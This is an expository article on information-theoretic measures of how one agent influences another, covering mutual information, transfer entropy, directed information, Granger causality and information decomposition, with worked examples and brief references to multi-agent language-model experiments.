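# Information-theoretic measures of one agent's influence over another

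## What it means to measure one agent's influence over another

Information-theoretic measures of influence quantify how much one agent's behaviour affects what another agent does, usually in bits, a unit of information. An agent is anything that senses some of its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program learning to play a game, a fish in a shoal, a person or a chatbot. Throughout, A is the source, the agent whose influence is being measured, and B is the target, the agent that may respond.

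Designers of multi-agent learning systems want to measure influence because agents that learn side by side often fail to coordinate. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to fix this by rewarding agents for affecting each other's actions, which requires measuring those effects. Researchers who study animal groups want to know which individuals a flock or herd follows, often from recorded movements alone.

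More recently, people concerned with human control of AI have wanted to know how far a person's instructions still determine what a system does, and how far AI systems steer one another. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies one of these measures, empowerment, to agents built on language models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask which model's opinion prevails when several different models share a system, and worry that such systems are becoming too complex for people to understand.

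All of these people face the same awkward fact, which is that two agents can behave in step without either one influencing the other.

### Policies, trajectories and a small example

A policy is the rule by which an agent acts. It gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, usually written π(a | s). A trajectory is the record of situations, actions, and any rewards over time. In the games that Jaques and colleagues study, every agent picks an action at each step, the combined actions move the world to a new state, and each agent collects its own reward, which may depend on what the others did. So agent A can influence agent B either by changing the world that B has to act in or by doing something that B sees and reacts to.

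A very small example will do for most purposes. In each round A signals "go" or "stop" with equal probability. B then does as signalled with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. Rounds are independent. Over many rounds, the four possible combinations turn up in these proportions:

| | B goes | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A signals go | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A signals stop | 0.05 | 0.45 |

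A measure of A's influence over B should be zero if B ignores A and tosses a coin. B would still match A's signal half the time in that case, so the match rate of 90 per cent can't itself be the measure of influence.

### Counting in bits

The tools come from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which set out to measure what gets through a noisy telegraph or telephone line. The starting point is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is:

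H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, and a biased coin falls somewhere in between. In the example B goes in half of all rounds, so someone who cannot see A's signals faces the full uncertainty of a fair coin:

H(B) = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit

Conditional entropy, H(B | A), is the uncertainty about B that remains, on average, for someone who does know what A did. After a "go" signal B goes with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. After "stop" the figures swap, which leaves the uncertainty the same:

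H(B | A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B:

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

One disobedient round in ten removes nearly half of the bit because the loss includes the uncertainty about which rounds were disobedient. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the errors, because the receiver does not know *which* symbols are wrong. If noise garbled half the symbols, subtraction would give 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do as well by tossing coins.

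In practical terms, a bit of mutual information is also one binary digit saved when keeping an exact record of B's actions over a very long run. Without A's signals, the best possible code uses 1,000 binary digits for every 1,000 rounds. With access to the signals, it uses about 469, a saving of 531, because the record only has to mark where B disobeyed. The saving would be the same if B did the opposite of the signal nine times in ten, because mutual information measures how predictable the signals make B's actions, whether B usually obeys or disobeys.

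There is another route to the same number, and several later measures take it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions, p and q, over the same outcomes:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

In *Measuring Information Transfer*, Schreiber explains the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the number of extra bits used when a code is designed for q but the outcomes follow p. Take q to be B's average behaviour, half go and half stop, and p to be B's behaviour after a "go" signal, 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits. The "stop" signal gives the same value. In general, mutual information is the average, over A's actions, of the divergence between B's behaviour after each action and B's average behaviour. Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence, here to 0.737 bits, but this asymmetry is between two descriptions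 of B and doesn't show which agent is influencing the other.

A channel turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities. B's policy is a channel whose input is A's signal and whose output is B's action. The mutual information depends on both the channel and how often A sends each signal. If A signals "go" in 90% of rounds and B's policy stays the same, mutual information drops to 0.211 bits. Most of that comes from the rare "stop", which shifts B by 1.79 bits, whereas the routine "go" shifts B by only 0.04. Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. For this B the capacity is 0.531 bits, which A reaches by signalling "go" and "stop" equally often.

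### Why mutual information cannot say who influences whom

Nothing in the calculation would change if A and B traded places. The formula can be written so that this is obvious:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Schreiber objects that mutual information stays the same when the two processes are swapped, so it cannot show the direction of influence. The table of proportions above also fits at least three different explanations.

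Three different stories produce the same four proportions and the same 0.531 bits. In the first, A signals and B follows. In the second, B chooses by tossing a coin, and A announces B's choice, correctly nine times in ten. In the third, a lamp switches at random between green and red. A always signals the lamp's color, while B ignores A and follows the lamp with probability 0.9.

The lamp is a common cause, a third factor that drives both agents and makes their actions correlate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt at irregular times but almost always together. A shared underground source seems much more likely than either geyser setting off the other.

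Looking at the order of events helps less than one might hope. If B is slower than A to react to the lamp, A's signal will come before B's action and predict it nicely. Schreiber makes this objection to the common practice of inserting a time lag into mutual information: the lagged version still picks up shared inputs and shared history. (Transfer entropy was the proposed repair.)

A more promising move is to bring the lamp into the calculation. Conditional mutual information asks how much A tells about B to someone who already knows a third variable Z:

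I(A; B | Z) = Σ p(a, b, z) log₂ [p(a, b | z) / (p(a | z) p(b | z))]

In the lamp story, the conditional mutual information is zero, as it should be, because A's signal adds nothing once the lamp's colour is known. But it is also zero if A copies the lamp and B, who cannot see the lamp, watches A. A's signal then drives B, but anyone who knows the colour already knows the signal. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) use a case with this structure in *Quantifying Causal Influences* to argue that conditioning can hide a strong influence.

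Conditioning can also reveal a dependence that plain mutual information misses. Suppose B follows the signal when a separate fair coin lands heads and does the opposite when it lands tails. The signal alone then gives no information about B's action, but the signal and the coin together determine it. This is called synergy, which is information that two variables give jointly but neither gives alone.

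The two lamp stories give the same joint probabilities for lamp, signal and action, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that two causal models can generate the same probabilities but predict different results if someone intervenes.

What separates them is a causal diagram. This is a drawing with an arrow from X to Y when changing X would change the probabilities of Y even with every other variable held fixed. Given the diagram, and provided it leaves out no hidden common cause, the probability of a whole set of outcomes is a product with one factor per variable, each depending only on the variables that point to it:

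P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ)

An intervention sets one variable from outside. In the diagram it erases the arrows leading into that variable, and in the formula it deletes that variable's factor and leaves the others alone. The usual notation is do(A = go), and P(B | do(A = go)) can differ a great deal from P(B | A = go). Suppose an experimenter takes over A's signal and picks it by tossing a fair coin:

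| Story | Observed I(A; B) | Chance that B goes when the experimenter forces "go" | I(A; B) under the experimenter's coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp → A → B | 0.531 | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| B → A | 0.531 | 0.5 | 0 |
| lamp → A, lamp → B | 0.531 | 0.5 | 0 |

To do this, someone must either set A's action or know enough of the diagram to work out the answer without setting it. Both can be hard with a flock of wild birds. With software, setting the action is often easy, and recent work on language models takes advantage of that.

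*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among three copies of the same model. Identical copies answering the same question share a very strong common cause, so their agreement is weak evidence that they influenced each other. The experiment therefore included a control in which each agent reconsidered the question for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' replies. When an agent changed its answer, the researchers tested what it would have answered after reading the round's messages but before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this early answer matched the changed answer in 65.4% of cases after debate, compared with 22.3% in the control. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was narrower, at 52.4% compared with 35.4%. These figures are percentages, not bits, but the logic is the same as in the table above, and the 65.4% alone would overstate the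 messages' effect.

Minegishi and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid a common cause. Their agents had to settle on one of several meaningless five-letter labels, so no shared knowledge could favour a winner, and each model started with a memory full of its own label. When 12 copies of a larger Claude model met 12 copies of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81% of the trials, against 50% by chance. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25%, which the researchers treat as roughly even. The experimenters can tell the direction of influence because they know which model started with which label.

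### Four questions for any measure

Researchers have proposed many replacements for plain mutual information, with different strengths. Four questions distinguish them fairly well, and mutual information does badly on all four.

A useful measure of influence should distinguish A's influence on B from B's influence on A, since one can be large while the other is small. Mutual information can't do this because it has a single value for the pair.

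*Is the measure zero when the source has no causal effect on the target?* Mutual information fails this test when both agents watch the lamp, because it is 0.531 bits even though B never looks at A. A measure can also be zero when the source does affect the target, as happens when B watches A and the measure conditions on the lamp.

*Does it count influence that is available but unused?* If A signals "go" in every round, mutual information falls to zero, because a signal that never varies carries no information. B's policy has not changed, and B would still stop nine times in ten if A signalled "stop", so capacity stays at 0.531. Janzing and colleagues call mutual information the factual influence and capacity the potential influence. They prefer the factual kind, partly because the effects of rare actions are hard to estimate from sparse data. That preference is sensible for analysing a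 record of what happened, but the zero is badly misleading for someone who wants to know what A *could* make B do.

Information-theoretic measures of influence do not show whether the target gains or loses. Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and these measures also leave it out. Suppose A can see a road that B cannot. A could signal "go" when the road is clear, or signal "go" when a truck is coming. If B follows the signal nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.531 bits in either case, because the calculation does not include B's welfare. Jaques and colleagues found that their influence reward raised cooperation in the games they tested, but they acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way.

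## Transfer entropy and directed information

Suppose A signals "go" or "stop" in each round by tossing a fair coin, and in the next round B does as A signalled with probability 0.9. A's signal comes before B's response, but this order alone doesn't establish the direction of influence, because B's own earlier actions also come before the response and may predict it just as well. In 2000 Schreiber proposed comparing two forecasts of B's next action, one from B's past actions alone and one from B's past actions together with A's. Transfer entropy is the number of bits by which the second forecast is less uncertain than the first.

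### What conditioning on the target's past removes

Let b′ be B's next action, b⁽ᵏ⁾ B's last k actions and a⁽ˡ⁾ A's last l actions. The transfer entropy from A to B is

T(A → B) = Σ p(b′, b⁽ᵏ⁾, a⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [p(b′ | b⁽ᵏ⁾, a⁽ˡ⁾) / p(b′ | b⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Transfer entropy is the conditional mutual information I(a⁽ˡ⁾; b′ | b⁽ᵏ⁾). It is also an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the extra code length per action when recording B with a code that ignores A.

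In the delayed game, B's past actions don't help predict its next one, because each responds to a separate coin toss. The uncertainty about B's next action given its past is therefore 1 bit. Knowing A's last signal as well reduces this to 0.469 bits, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.531 bits per round. The transfer entropy from B to A is zero, because A's next signal is a new coin toss that can't be predicted from either agent's past.

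Conditioning on B's past matters when that past helps predict B's next action. If A and B both alternate between going and stopping out of habit, and happen to be in step, A's last action predicts B's next action perfectly, so their time-lagged mutual information is 1 bit. Transfer entropy is zero because B's last action already determines its next one.

Schreiber found the same thing in a simulated chain of 100 units, each driven only by its neighbour on one side. At one driving strength, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring units then shared 1 bit of mutual information, while transfer entropy was zero. Near that strength, lagged mutual information was positive in both directions. Transfer entropy against the direction of driving was consistent with zero at every strength he tried.

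Schreiber also analysed the heart rate and breathing rate of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. Lagged mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than in the other direction. This case is less clear than the simulation because nobody knew the right answer beforehand, and Schreiber conceded that an external trigger could be driving both signals. Conditioning on B's past removes the effect of a common cause only to the extent that B's past reveals it. Schreiber advises conditioning on the common cause as well if the analyst has a record of it.

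Amblard and Michel's *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) traces equivalent measures to the physicist Milan Paluš, who was working at about the same time as Schreiber, and to the econometrician Christian Gouriéroux and his colleagues in 1987. Schreiber's name, "transfer entropy", became the standard one, though *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), a page of research notes, objects that the quantity is an information, not an entropy.

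### How much history to include

The analyst chooses k and l, and a bad choice can create influence out of nothing.

If the source's history is cut too short, the usual result is only that some influence goes undetected. For example, if B responds to A's signal three rounds late and l is 1, the transfer entropy is zero. Schreiber nevertheless considered l = 1 usually preferable to l = k, for computational reasons.

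Using too short a history for the target is worse, because it can produce positive transfer entropy where there is no influence. Suppose B ignores A and, with probability 0.9, repeats its own action from two rounds earlier, while A copies B's previous action. With a one-round history of B (k = 1), the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.531 bits, the same as for an agent that really does follow A. This happens because A's last action is a copy of B's action two rounds before the one being predicted, which the one-round history omits. With k = 2, the history includes that action and the transfer entropy drops to zero.

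For this reason *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) recommends letting k go to infinity, in general, before interpreting the result as a transfer of information. This is rarely possible with real data, because even an agent with two actions has 1,024 possible histories of length ten, and most recordings will contain too few examples of each.

A short history of B may not be enough even when the whole system has a short memory. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, discuss pairs of processes whose next step depends only on the last d rounds of both. B's record on its own can still have a much longer memory, because B's older actions give information about what A did recently. If the history lengths k and l are both at least d, the forecast from the two records is as good as it can be, while the forecast from B's record alone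 is worse than it would be with B's full history. Truncating the history can then only widen the gap between the forecasts, so it gives an upper bound in this case. To get a lower bound, the analyst can condition on B's entire past and A's older actions, and count only what A's recent actions add.

### Directed information

Hans Marko, a German professor of communication, had already studied the direction of information flow in the 1960s and early 1970s. His theory, best known from a 1973 paper, describes a dialogue in which each party both produces and receives information. According to Tsur and colleagues, Marko splits the uncertainty about an agent's next action, given its own past, into two parts. Directed transinformation is the part that the other agent's past removes, and free information is the part that remains. In the delayed game, B's 1 bit splits into 0.531 bits of transinformation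 from A and 0.469 bits of free information, while all of A's 1 bit is free information.

Marko applied this to recorded sequences of actions by two monkeys. He described a "dictator" pattern, in which one animal generates more free information than the other and transmits more to it than it receives. In a "hero" pattern, the two animals generate about equal free information, but one still has the stronger influence. By these definitions, A is a dictator in the delayed game, even if it is a helpful guide.

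James Massey took up Marko's idea in 1990 to solve a problem with Shannon's channel capacity. Capacity is a maximum of mutual information, which can overstate how much the sender transmits when the sender sees what the receiver gets and reacts to it. Suppose B chooses its action by a fair coin toss in every round, ignoring A, and A repeats B's last action. After ten rounds, their records share 9 bits of mutual information, even though A has transmitted nothing to B.

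Massey's replacement was directed information. Write Aⁱ for all of A's actions from round 1 to round i, and Aᵢ for the action in round i alone, and likewise for B. Over n rounds,

I(Aⁿ → Bⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁱ; Bᵢ | Bⁱ⁻¹), summed over i = 1, …, n

Each term measures how much A's actions so far improve a forecast of B's action in round i that already uses B's earlier actions. If A only repeats B's earlier actions, every term is zero.

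Gerhard Kramer, who extended the theory to networks with feedback in his 1998 thesis, explained the difference from mutual information through what he called causal conditioning. The ordinary conditional probability of B's record given A's record is

p(bⁿ | aⁿ) = Π p(bᵢ | bⁱ⁻¹, aⁿ)

Every factor uses the whole of A's record, including actions that A takes after B has acted. Kramer's version stops at the current round:

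p(bⁿ ‖ aⁿ) = Π p(bᵢ | bⁱ⁻¹, aⁱ)

Directed information is the entropy of B's record minus its causally conditioned entropy, H(Bⁿ) − H(Bⁿ ‖ Aⁿ). The double bar denotes causal conditioning and is unrelated to the one in the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If A repeats B's last action, A's action in round 6 reveals what B did in round 5. Ordinary conditioning counts that later action as information about B's earlier one, while causal conditioning excludes it.

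### Whether the source's present action counts

Each term of the directed information splits into a part for A's past and a part for A's present:

I(Aⁱ; Bᵢ | Bⁱ⁻¹) = I(Aⁱ⁻¹; Bᵢ | Bⁱ⁻¹) + I(Aᵢ; Bᵢ | Aⁱ⁻¹, Bⁱ⁻¹)

Each step's term in the directed information from A has one part for A's past and one for A's present. The part for A's past is transfer entropy, except that both agents' histories go back to the first round instead of having a fixed length. Amblard and Michel call the part for A's present the instantaneous information exchange. Massey's measure includes it, while Marko's and Schreiber's leave it out. Directed information is also a running total over an interaction, whereas transfer entropy is an amount per step.

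Over ten rounds of the delayed game, the term for round 1 is zero, because B is responding to a signal from before the record began. Each of the other nine rounds contributes 0.531 bits, all of it from A's past:

I(A¹⁰ → B¹⁰) = 9 × 0.531 = 4.78 bits

The directed information from B to A is zero. Dividing 4.78 bits by ten rounds gives 0.478 bits per round. This average approaches the transfer entropy of 0.531 bits as the record gets longer, because the first round, which contributes nothing, makes up a smaller share of the total.

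In the original game, where B sees A's signal and acts on it within the same round, transfer entropy is instead zero in both directions, because no past action helps to predict anything. Directed information from A to B is 5.31 bits over ten rounds, which seems right, but swapping the letters in Massey's formula also gives 5.31 bits from B to A. The instantaneous exchange is symmetric, as plain mutual information is, so it cannot be used to tell who moved first. The analyst has to know the order of play and include the present action only for the agent that moves first.

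If A and B choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice, neither action can be a response to the other, so any instantaneous exchange must have another source, such as a common cause. Slow recording also produces instantaneous exchange. For example, a camera that photographs two people once a minute will show a question and its answer as simultaneous. Amblard and Michel warn that it is unrealistic to assume there is no instantaneous exchange when a system changes faster than it is sampled.

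### The conservation law and feedback

Mutual information over the whole interaction is exactly the sum of a flow in each direction, provided that one of the flows leaves out the present action:

I(Aⁿ; Bⁿ) = I(Aⁿ → Bⁿ) + I(Bⁿ⁻¹ → Aⁿ)

The delayed directed information from B to A, I(Bⁿ⁻¹ → Aⁿ), is the sum of the terms I(Bⁱ⁻¹; Aᵢ | Aⁱ⁻¹), which include B's actions only from before round i. According to Tsur and colleagues, Marko was the first to discuss this conservation of information and Massey later formalised it.

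The proof is short. Multiplying the probabilities of all the actions in the order of play gives the probability of the two records together:

p(aⁿ, bⁿ) = p(aⁿ ‖ bⁿ⁻¹) p(bⁿ ‖ aⁿ)

If we divide both sides by p(aⁿ) p(bⁿ), take logarithms and average, the left side becomes the mutual information. On the right, the factor for B's actions becomes the directed information from A to B, and the factor for A's actions becomes the delayed directed information from B to A.

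Neither flow can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. If A takes no notice of B, the flow from B to A is zero and the directed information from A to B equals the mutual information. Feedback means that A's choices do depend on what B did earlier. Part of the total then belongs to the flow from B to A, and as long as both flows are positive, each is smaller than the total. Here are the values in bits for ten rounds of four games:

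| Game | Mutual information | Directed information, A to B | Delayed directed information, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B follows A within the round | 5.31 | 5.31 | 0 |
| B follows A one round later | 4.78 | 4.78 | 0 |
| B tosses a coin, A repeats B's last action | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Each follows the other's last action with probability 0.9 | 4.44 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

In the game in which each agent follows the other, the directed information from A to B is 2.22 bits, down from 4.78 in the one-way delayed game, even though B responds to A by exactly the same rule. From round 3 onwards, the action B responds to is mostly a copy of B's own action from the round before it. B's record already predicts much of that action, so each round adds only 0.211 bits instead of 0.531. Directed information measures what A contributes beyond B's own past, so an agent that mostly copies B contributes little, however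 closely B follows it. Transfer entropy with k = 1 would still give 0.531 in this game, which overstates the improvement in the forecast but describes B's policy better.

### Granger causality

Economists and neuroscientists usually meet these ideas as Granger causality. In 1956 the mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested that one signal causes another if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second. The economist Clive Granger turned this into a test. A Granger-causes B if leaving A's past out of all the available past records makes the forecast of B's next step worse.

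Whether A Granger-causes B depends on which records are available. Suppose A passes a message to C, who passes it to B. A Granger-causes B if only the records of A and B are available, but not if C's record is available too, because A's past then doesn't improve a prediction of B that already uses C's past. Amblard and Michel use a chain like this to show that a new measurement can overturn the conclusion.

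In practice, forecasters usually fit a linear equation and judge it by the average squared error. John Geweke, another econometrician, proposed in 1982 to measure the strength of Granger causality as

F(A → B) = ln [error variance using B's past / error variance using the past of both]

In an example with continuous actions, A's action in each round is a random number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and B's next action is that number plus independent normal noise, also with variance 1. Using A's record to predict B's next action reduces the error variance from 2 to 1, so F = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and the transfer entropy is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits.

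For Gaussian variables, Granger causality and transfer entropy are equal apart from a factor of two and the choice of logarithm, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in 2009. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, so comparing entropies amounts to comparing error variances. Geweke had already shown, also for Gaussian variables, that mutual information per step is the sum of an index for each direction and an index for instantaneous coupling. These indices correspond to the two transfer entropies and the instantaneous exchange described above.

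The equivalence between Granger causality and transfer entropy fails outside the Gaussian case. Amblard and Michel give the example of a process that depends on the square of another process's last value. Positive and negative values of the same size have the same effect, so knowing that value doesn't improve a linear forecast, and the usual test finds no Granger causality. Transfer entropy is positive because it allows for any kind of dependence, but it generally takes more data to estimate.

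### Better prediction

The notes in *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* express doubt that any of these quantities is a compelling formalisation of causality, since they seem to ignore confounding. The notes add that a 2011 paper by Maxim Raginsky weakens this doubt. As Tsur and colleagues present Raginsky's result, causal conditioning on A's actions gives the same probabilities for B as setting A's whole sequence of actions from outside. This holds when the system contains only the two processes. It fails if they have a hidden common cause, which the records of A and B cannot rule out.

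Transfer entropy and directed information establish only that A's record improves predictions of B. Tsur and colleagues report that directed information is the extra growth in a gambler's wealth from seeing a second record as it unfolds. Suppose a gambler bets at even odds on each of B's actions in the delayed game, always staking 90% of her money on the action that A signalled a round earlier and 10% on the other. Her money is multiplied by 1.8 when B obeys and by 0.2 when B doesn't. That averages 0.531 doublings per bet, or 4.78 doublings over the nine rounds in which she has a signal to use. She would do equally well if B never looked at A, and instead A announced the colour of a lamp that B followed one round late.

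## Correlation and coordination mistaken for influence

Someone betting on B's actions can use A's record without knowing why it predicts them, but someone asking whether A influences B needs to know why. Suppose both agents see a fair coin toss at the start of each round, but the analyst does not. A immediately signals "go" for heads and "stop" for tails. B acts on the same toss one round later and never looks at A, so A's signals predict B's actions without influencing them.

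B's own record is a string of independent tosses, so it is no help in forecasting B's next action, b′. A's last signal gives the answer exactly. The transfer entropy from A to B is

H(b′ | B's past) − H(b′ | B's past, A's past) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

per round, which is the maximum for a target with two actions. From B to A it is zero, because A's next signal depends on a toss that hasn't happened yet. Over ten rounds the directed information from A to B is 9 bits. These numbers look like a strong one-way influence, yet B would do exactly the same if A didn't exist. More data wouldn't help, since 1 bit is the true value of the transfer entropy and not a bad estimate of it.

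### When conditioning on the common cause works

The usual defence of transfer entropy is that the analyst left out the coin. Conditional transfer entropy adds the record of a third process, C, to both forecasts:

T(A → B | C) = I(A's past; b′ | B's past, C's past)

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) explains that Sun and Bollt, who called this causation entropy, wanted to distinguish direct influence from influence that passes through an intermediary. The same formula also handles a common cause, much as conditioning on the lamp did, so the false influence disappears if C is the coin.

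However, this correction removes the whole error only if the analyst's record of the common cause is accurate. If the record of the coin is wrong one time in ten, it leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about b′. A's signal is never wrong, so it removes all of that uncertainty, and the conditional transfer entropy is 0.469 bits. Conditioning on a fairly accurate record therefore removes only about half of the error.

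If A always copied the coin, conditioning on the coin would also hide any real influence, as it could with the lamp. If A miscopies one toss in ten, B's response to those mistakes shows whether B follows A or the coin. The conditional transfer entropy is 0.469 bits if B follows A, and zero if B follows the coin.

When both agents are software, the experimenter can often record the common cause, because it is a shared prompt, a public signal or the seed of a random number generator. If a long prompt occurs only once, there are no other rounds with the same prompt to compare, but the experimenter can run the agents on it many times. With people and animals, the common cause may be a rumour or a smell that nobody thought to record.

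### A bit that neither agent supplies alone

James and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when there is no hidden cause. Let A signal "stay" or "switch" by tossing a fair coin. In the next round B repeats its last action after "stay" and reverses it after "switch":

| B's last action | A's signal | B's next action |
|---|---|---|
| go | stay | go |
| go | switch | stop |
| stop | stay | stop |
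| stop | switch | go |

All four rows are equally likely. Neither A's signal nor B's last action alone gives any information about whether B will go or stop, but together they determine it. This is the exclusive-or function, and the 1 bit of information the two inputs provide is entirely synergistic.

The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, because A's signal removes all the uncertainty that remains once B's past is known. But B's past also contributes 1 bit once A's past is known. The two contributions add up to 2 bits, although the action has only 1 bit of entropy. James and colleagues use "information flow" only for information in B whose cause lies solely in A's past, and conclude that transfer entropy overestimates it.

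The objection here is to treating the whole bit as A's own contribution, which is narrower than the objection raised by the hidden coin. A does influence B, since replacing "stay" with "switch" always reverses B's next action. If A can see what B did last, it can make B go or stop at will. If it can't, it controls only whether B changes. James and colleagues grant that a positive transfer entropy "certainly implies a kind of influence", but the hidden coin shows that this is not always true.

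In their other example, transfer entropy makes the opposite error and misses influence that exists. A and a third agent, C, each toss a fair coin to choose between "go" and "stop". B goes in the next round if their signals differ and stops if they match. The transfer entropy from A to B and from C to B is zero, although either agent could reverse B's action by changing its signal. A network that linked only pairs with positive transfer entropy would leave all three agents unconnected. James and colleagues suggest a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join three or more members.

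Conditioning on the hidden coin lowered A's transfer entropy from 1 bit to zero, whereas conditioning on C's signals raises it from zero to 1 bit. So conditioning on a variable doesn't simply subtract that variable's influence.

Conditioning on every available record is risky. Suppose A signals the result of its own coin toss each round, B copies a hidden coin one round late, and C announces whether A's signal matched the hidden coin. A has no effect on B, and the plain transfer entropy from A to B is correctly zero. Conditioning on C's announcements raises it to 1 bit, because A's signal and the announcement together reveal the hidden toss that B copies. *Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) criticises the belief that conditioning on more and more records makes an analysis sharper. The analyst needs some idea of what causes what before choosing the records.

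### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a way to separate these contributions, partial information decomposition. It divides the information that two sources give about an outcome into what only the first gives (U₁), what only the second gives (U₂), what either would give (R, for redundant) and what they give only together (S, for synergistic). With A's past as the first source, B's past as the second and b′ as the outcome:

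I(A's past; b′) = U₁ + R

I(B's past; b′) = U₂ + R

I(A's past, B's past; b′) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

Subtracting the second line from the third gives the transfer entropy, U₁ + S. Conditioning on B's past removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. U₁ is an obvious candidate for A's own influence, but the three equations have four unknowns, so solving them requires a separate definition of one unknown.

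The definition hardly matters in the stay-or-switch game, because both sides of the first two equations are zero, so the whole bit must be synergistic if no part can be negative. In a second example, B has two advisers, A and C, who choose their signals by tossing separate fair coins. B goes in the next round exactly when both signalled "go". B's action has 0.811 bits of entropy. Each adviser's signal alone gives 0.311 bits about it, and the two together give all 0.811.

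The redundant part could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits. One could argue that it is zero because the advisers' coins are independent and so share no information. Each adviser then has 0.311 bits of unique influence, and 0.189 bits are synergistic. One could also argue that it is 0.311 bits because a "stop" from either adviser reveals the same thing, that B will stop. Neither adviser then has any unique influence, and the synergy is 0.5 bits. Both arguments are reasonable, and we can't use the data to choose between them.

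A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two sources' separate amounts of information, which is 0.311 bits here. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) says the rule is standard for Gaussian variables but may be inappropriate elsewhere. The rule compares how much the sources reveal, not what they reveal. If B had four actions and used them to copy both signals exactly, each adviser would supply one bit of its own, but the rule would count 1 bit as redundant and assign no unique information to either adviser.

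Researchers have proposed many alternatives, drawing on neuroscience, cryptography and game theory. Riedl and Rosas (October 2026) report that many of these agree in practical cases, but that some of the requirements behind them are incompatible with each other. They conclude that none is best for every purpose and that the choice has to depend on the problem. A full decomposition is also unmanageable for six or more variables, because the number of separate parts grows so fast with the number of sources.

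In *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024) divide the total uncertainty about the target's next state into these three components and a "causality leak", the uncertainty the recorded variables leave unexplained. They report that the method identified the known dependencies in all 17 test systems, including cases where conditional transfer entropy failed. But the leak can be zero even when there is a hidden common cause. In the hidden-coin game, A's signal already determines b′, so there is no leak and the whole bit counts as unique causality from A.

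### Intrinsic, shared and synergistic flow

*Modes of Information Flow* takes its definition of intrinsic flow from cryptography. In the setup, one person knows A's past, another knows B's next action, and the two want to agree on a secret key. An eavesdropper hears everything they say to each other and also knows the past of the rest of the system. Intrinsic flow is the rate at which the pair can produce key bits that remain secret from the eavesdropper.

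That rate is hard to calculate, so James and colleagues use an upper bound, the intrinsic mutual information. It is the smallest value of I(A's past; b′ | Z) over every way of garbling B's past into a variable Z. Leaving B's past ungarbled gives the transfer entropy, and garbling it completely gives the lagged mutual information, so the minimum, called intrinsic flow, can't exceed either. Subtracting intrinsic flow from the lagged mutual information gives shared flow, and subtracting it from the transfer entropy gives synergistic flow.

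Here are the values in bits for four games:

| Game | Lagged mutual information | Transfer entropy | Intrinsic | Shared | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A one round later | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B alternate in step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B stays or switches as A signals | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A hidden coin drives both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unique, redundant and synergistic parts have the same values in these simple games. In general, intrinsic flow and unique information differ, and James and colleagues don't require their flows to add up to a fixed total.

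The first and last rows are identical because the two games, like the lamp stories, produce the same records. Dividing the information more finely doesn't distinguish the games. If an eavesdropper knew everything else, including how the coin landed, the intrinsic flow would be zero, but this is the earlier defence again, and it works only if the coin's outcome is recorded.

A 2026 revision of *Modes of Information Flow* compares the daily rises and falls of 252 American stocks with those of the S&P 500 index between 2000 and 2008. It found a statistically significant intrinsic flow from the index to 80 of the stocks, and none from any stock to the index. James and colleagues describe the index as driving those 80 stocks. But an index is a weighted average of share prices, so it can't act on anything. It seems more likely that the prices of some stocks adjusted late to news that had already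 moved the others.

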